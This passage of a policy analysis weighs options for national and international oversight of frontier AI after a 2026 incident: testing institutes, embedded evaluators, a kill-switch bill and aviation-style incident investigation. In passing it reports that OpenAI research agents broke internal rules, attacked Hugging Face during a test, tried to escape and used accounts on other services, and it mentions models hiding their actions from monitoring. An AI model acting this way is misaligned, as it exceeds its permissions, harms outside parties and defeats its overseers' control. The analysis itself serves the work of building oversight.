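National governments and developers already meet some of these requirements, mostly through voluntary arrangements. One example is the US order of June 2026 on early access to models. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying which models it covers. The process for choosing those models is classified.

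The order would have had a more basic problem with this incident, because the research model mainly responsible had no release date and so no pre-release period in which officials could examine it. Rules triggered by a product launch miss models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable.

Government institutes also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had an agreement with OpenAI since 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) cited the UK institute's finding that such models were increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step cyber operations. So before the attack, a government body had identified the ability that made it possible, but its tests could not reveal that OpenAI's agents were already breaking rules inside the company.

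Embedded evaluators could have seen that. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. This is the closest existing arrangement to inspection, and the companies can begin it without a treaty. Evaluators would meet most of the requirements if they could read security alerts and warn a government without the company's permission, but they would add much less if they saw only finished models or needed permission to publish.

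*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would go further in one respect, by requiring large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain events, such as a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only if these happened outside "structured testing".

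Under that wording, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A better rule would exempt what a model does inside a test environment and cover anything it does outside. It would also cover attempts to escape, since those attempts gave the most useful warnings in this case.

### Whether an international body needs its own access

Everyone who wants international oversight has to decide whether it should use these national arrangements or have its own right to enter companies and see their records. A declaration by 22 leaders on the day the Panel published its brief left this open. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and also to explore a new institution that could "enable verification". (dpa-AFX counted 22 countries, but two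 of the signatories are Finnish and one heads the European Commission, which leaves 20.)

The two leaders behind the declaration lean toward different bodies. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it involves the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take up the issue, because those groups are more focused. SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* reports both views from interviews with Politico.

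People who want to build on national institutes can point out that these already have trained staff and working relationships with developers. A new body would spend years hiring people with the same rare skills, possibly from the institutes. Companies may also share more with their own government than with an organisation that includes their government's rivals. Records of an incident like this one contain details of security flaws, and each extra organisation that holds them increases the risk of theft.

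In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with the Panel's work. If the institutes sent the Panel their findings in confidence, it could look for patterns across companies without its own inspectors. But an institute that had promised a company secrecy might be able to share little.

Supporters of independent access reply that national institutes answer to governments with their own interests. The US government wants American companies to stay ahead, and might play down an incident that embarrassed one of them. Most countries have no institute able to check what the Americans or the British tell them. A developer that gives access under a voluntary agreement can also withdraw that access after a critical report. Participants in the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues generally saw a need for independent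 evaluation beyond the government institutes, but did not necessarily want an international body to provide it.

Air accident investigations offer a way to combine the two. Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can each send a representative, and investigators are supposed to circulate a preliminary report within 30 days. An AI version could let the developer's home government lead while other affected countries send experts. A 30-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 19 August, a week before OpenAI published its own report.

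Governments would disagree over which countries counted as affected. OpenAI found that its agents had also used accounts on four other online services during the attack, and an incident can involve companies in several countries before anyone traces it. The arrangement would also fail if the home government refused to investigate. An international body could have the right to send its own team in that case. Governments might accept this more readily than permanent inspectors, because they could avoid a visit by investigating the incident themselves.

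Even this modest version would need the United States and China. Neither signed the September declaration, and neither did Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The declaration creates no agency or testing system and doesn't define the capability levels at which governments should meet. Its signatories could still start among themselves by agreeing on a common incident report form and sharing what their regulators learn. The Commission's president signed the declaration, and the Commission can already demand documents from American developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU.
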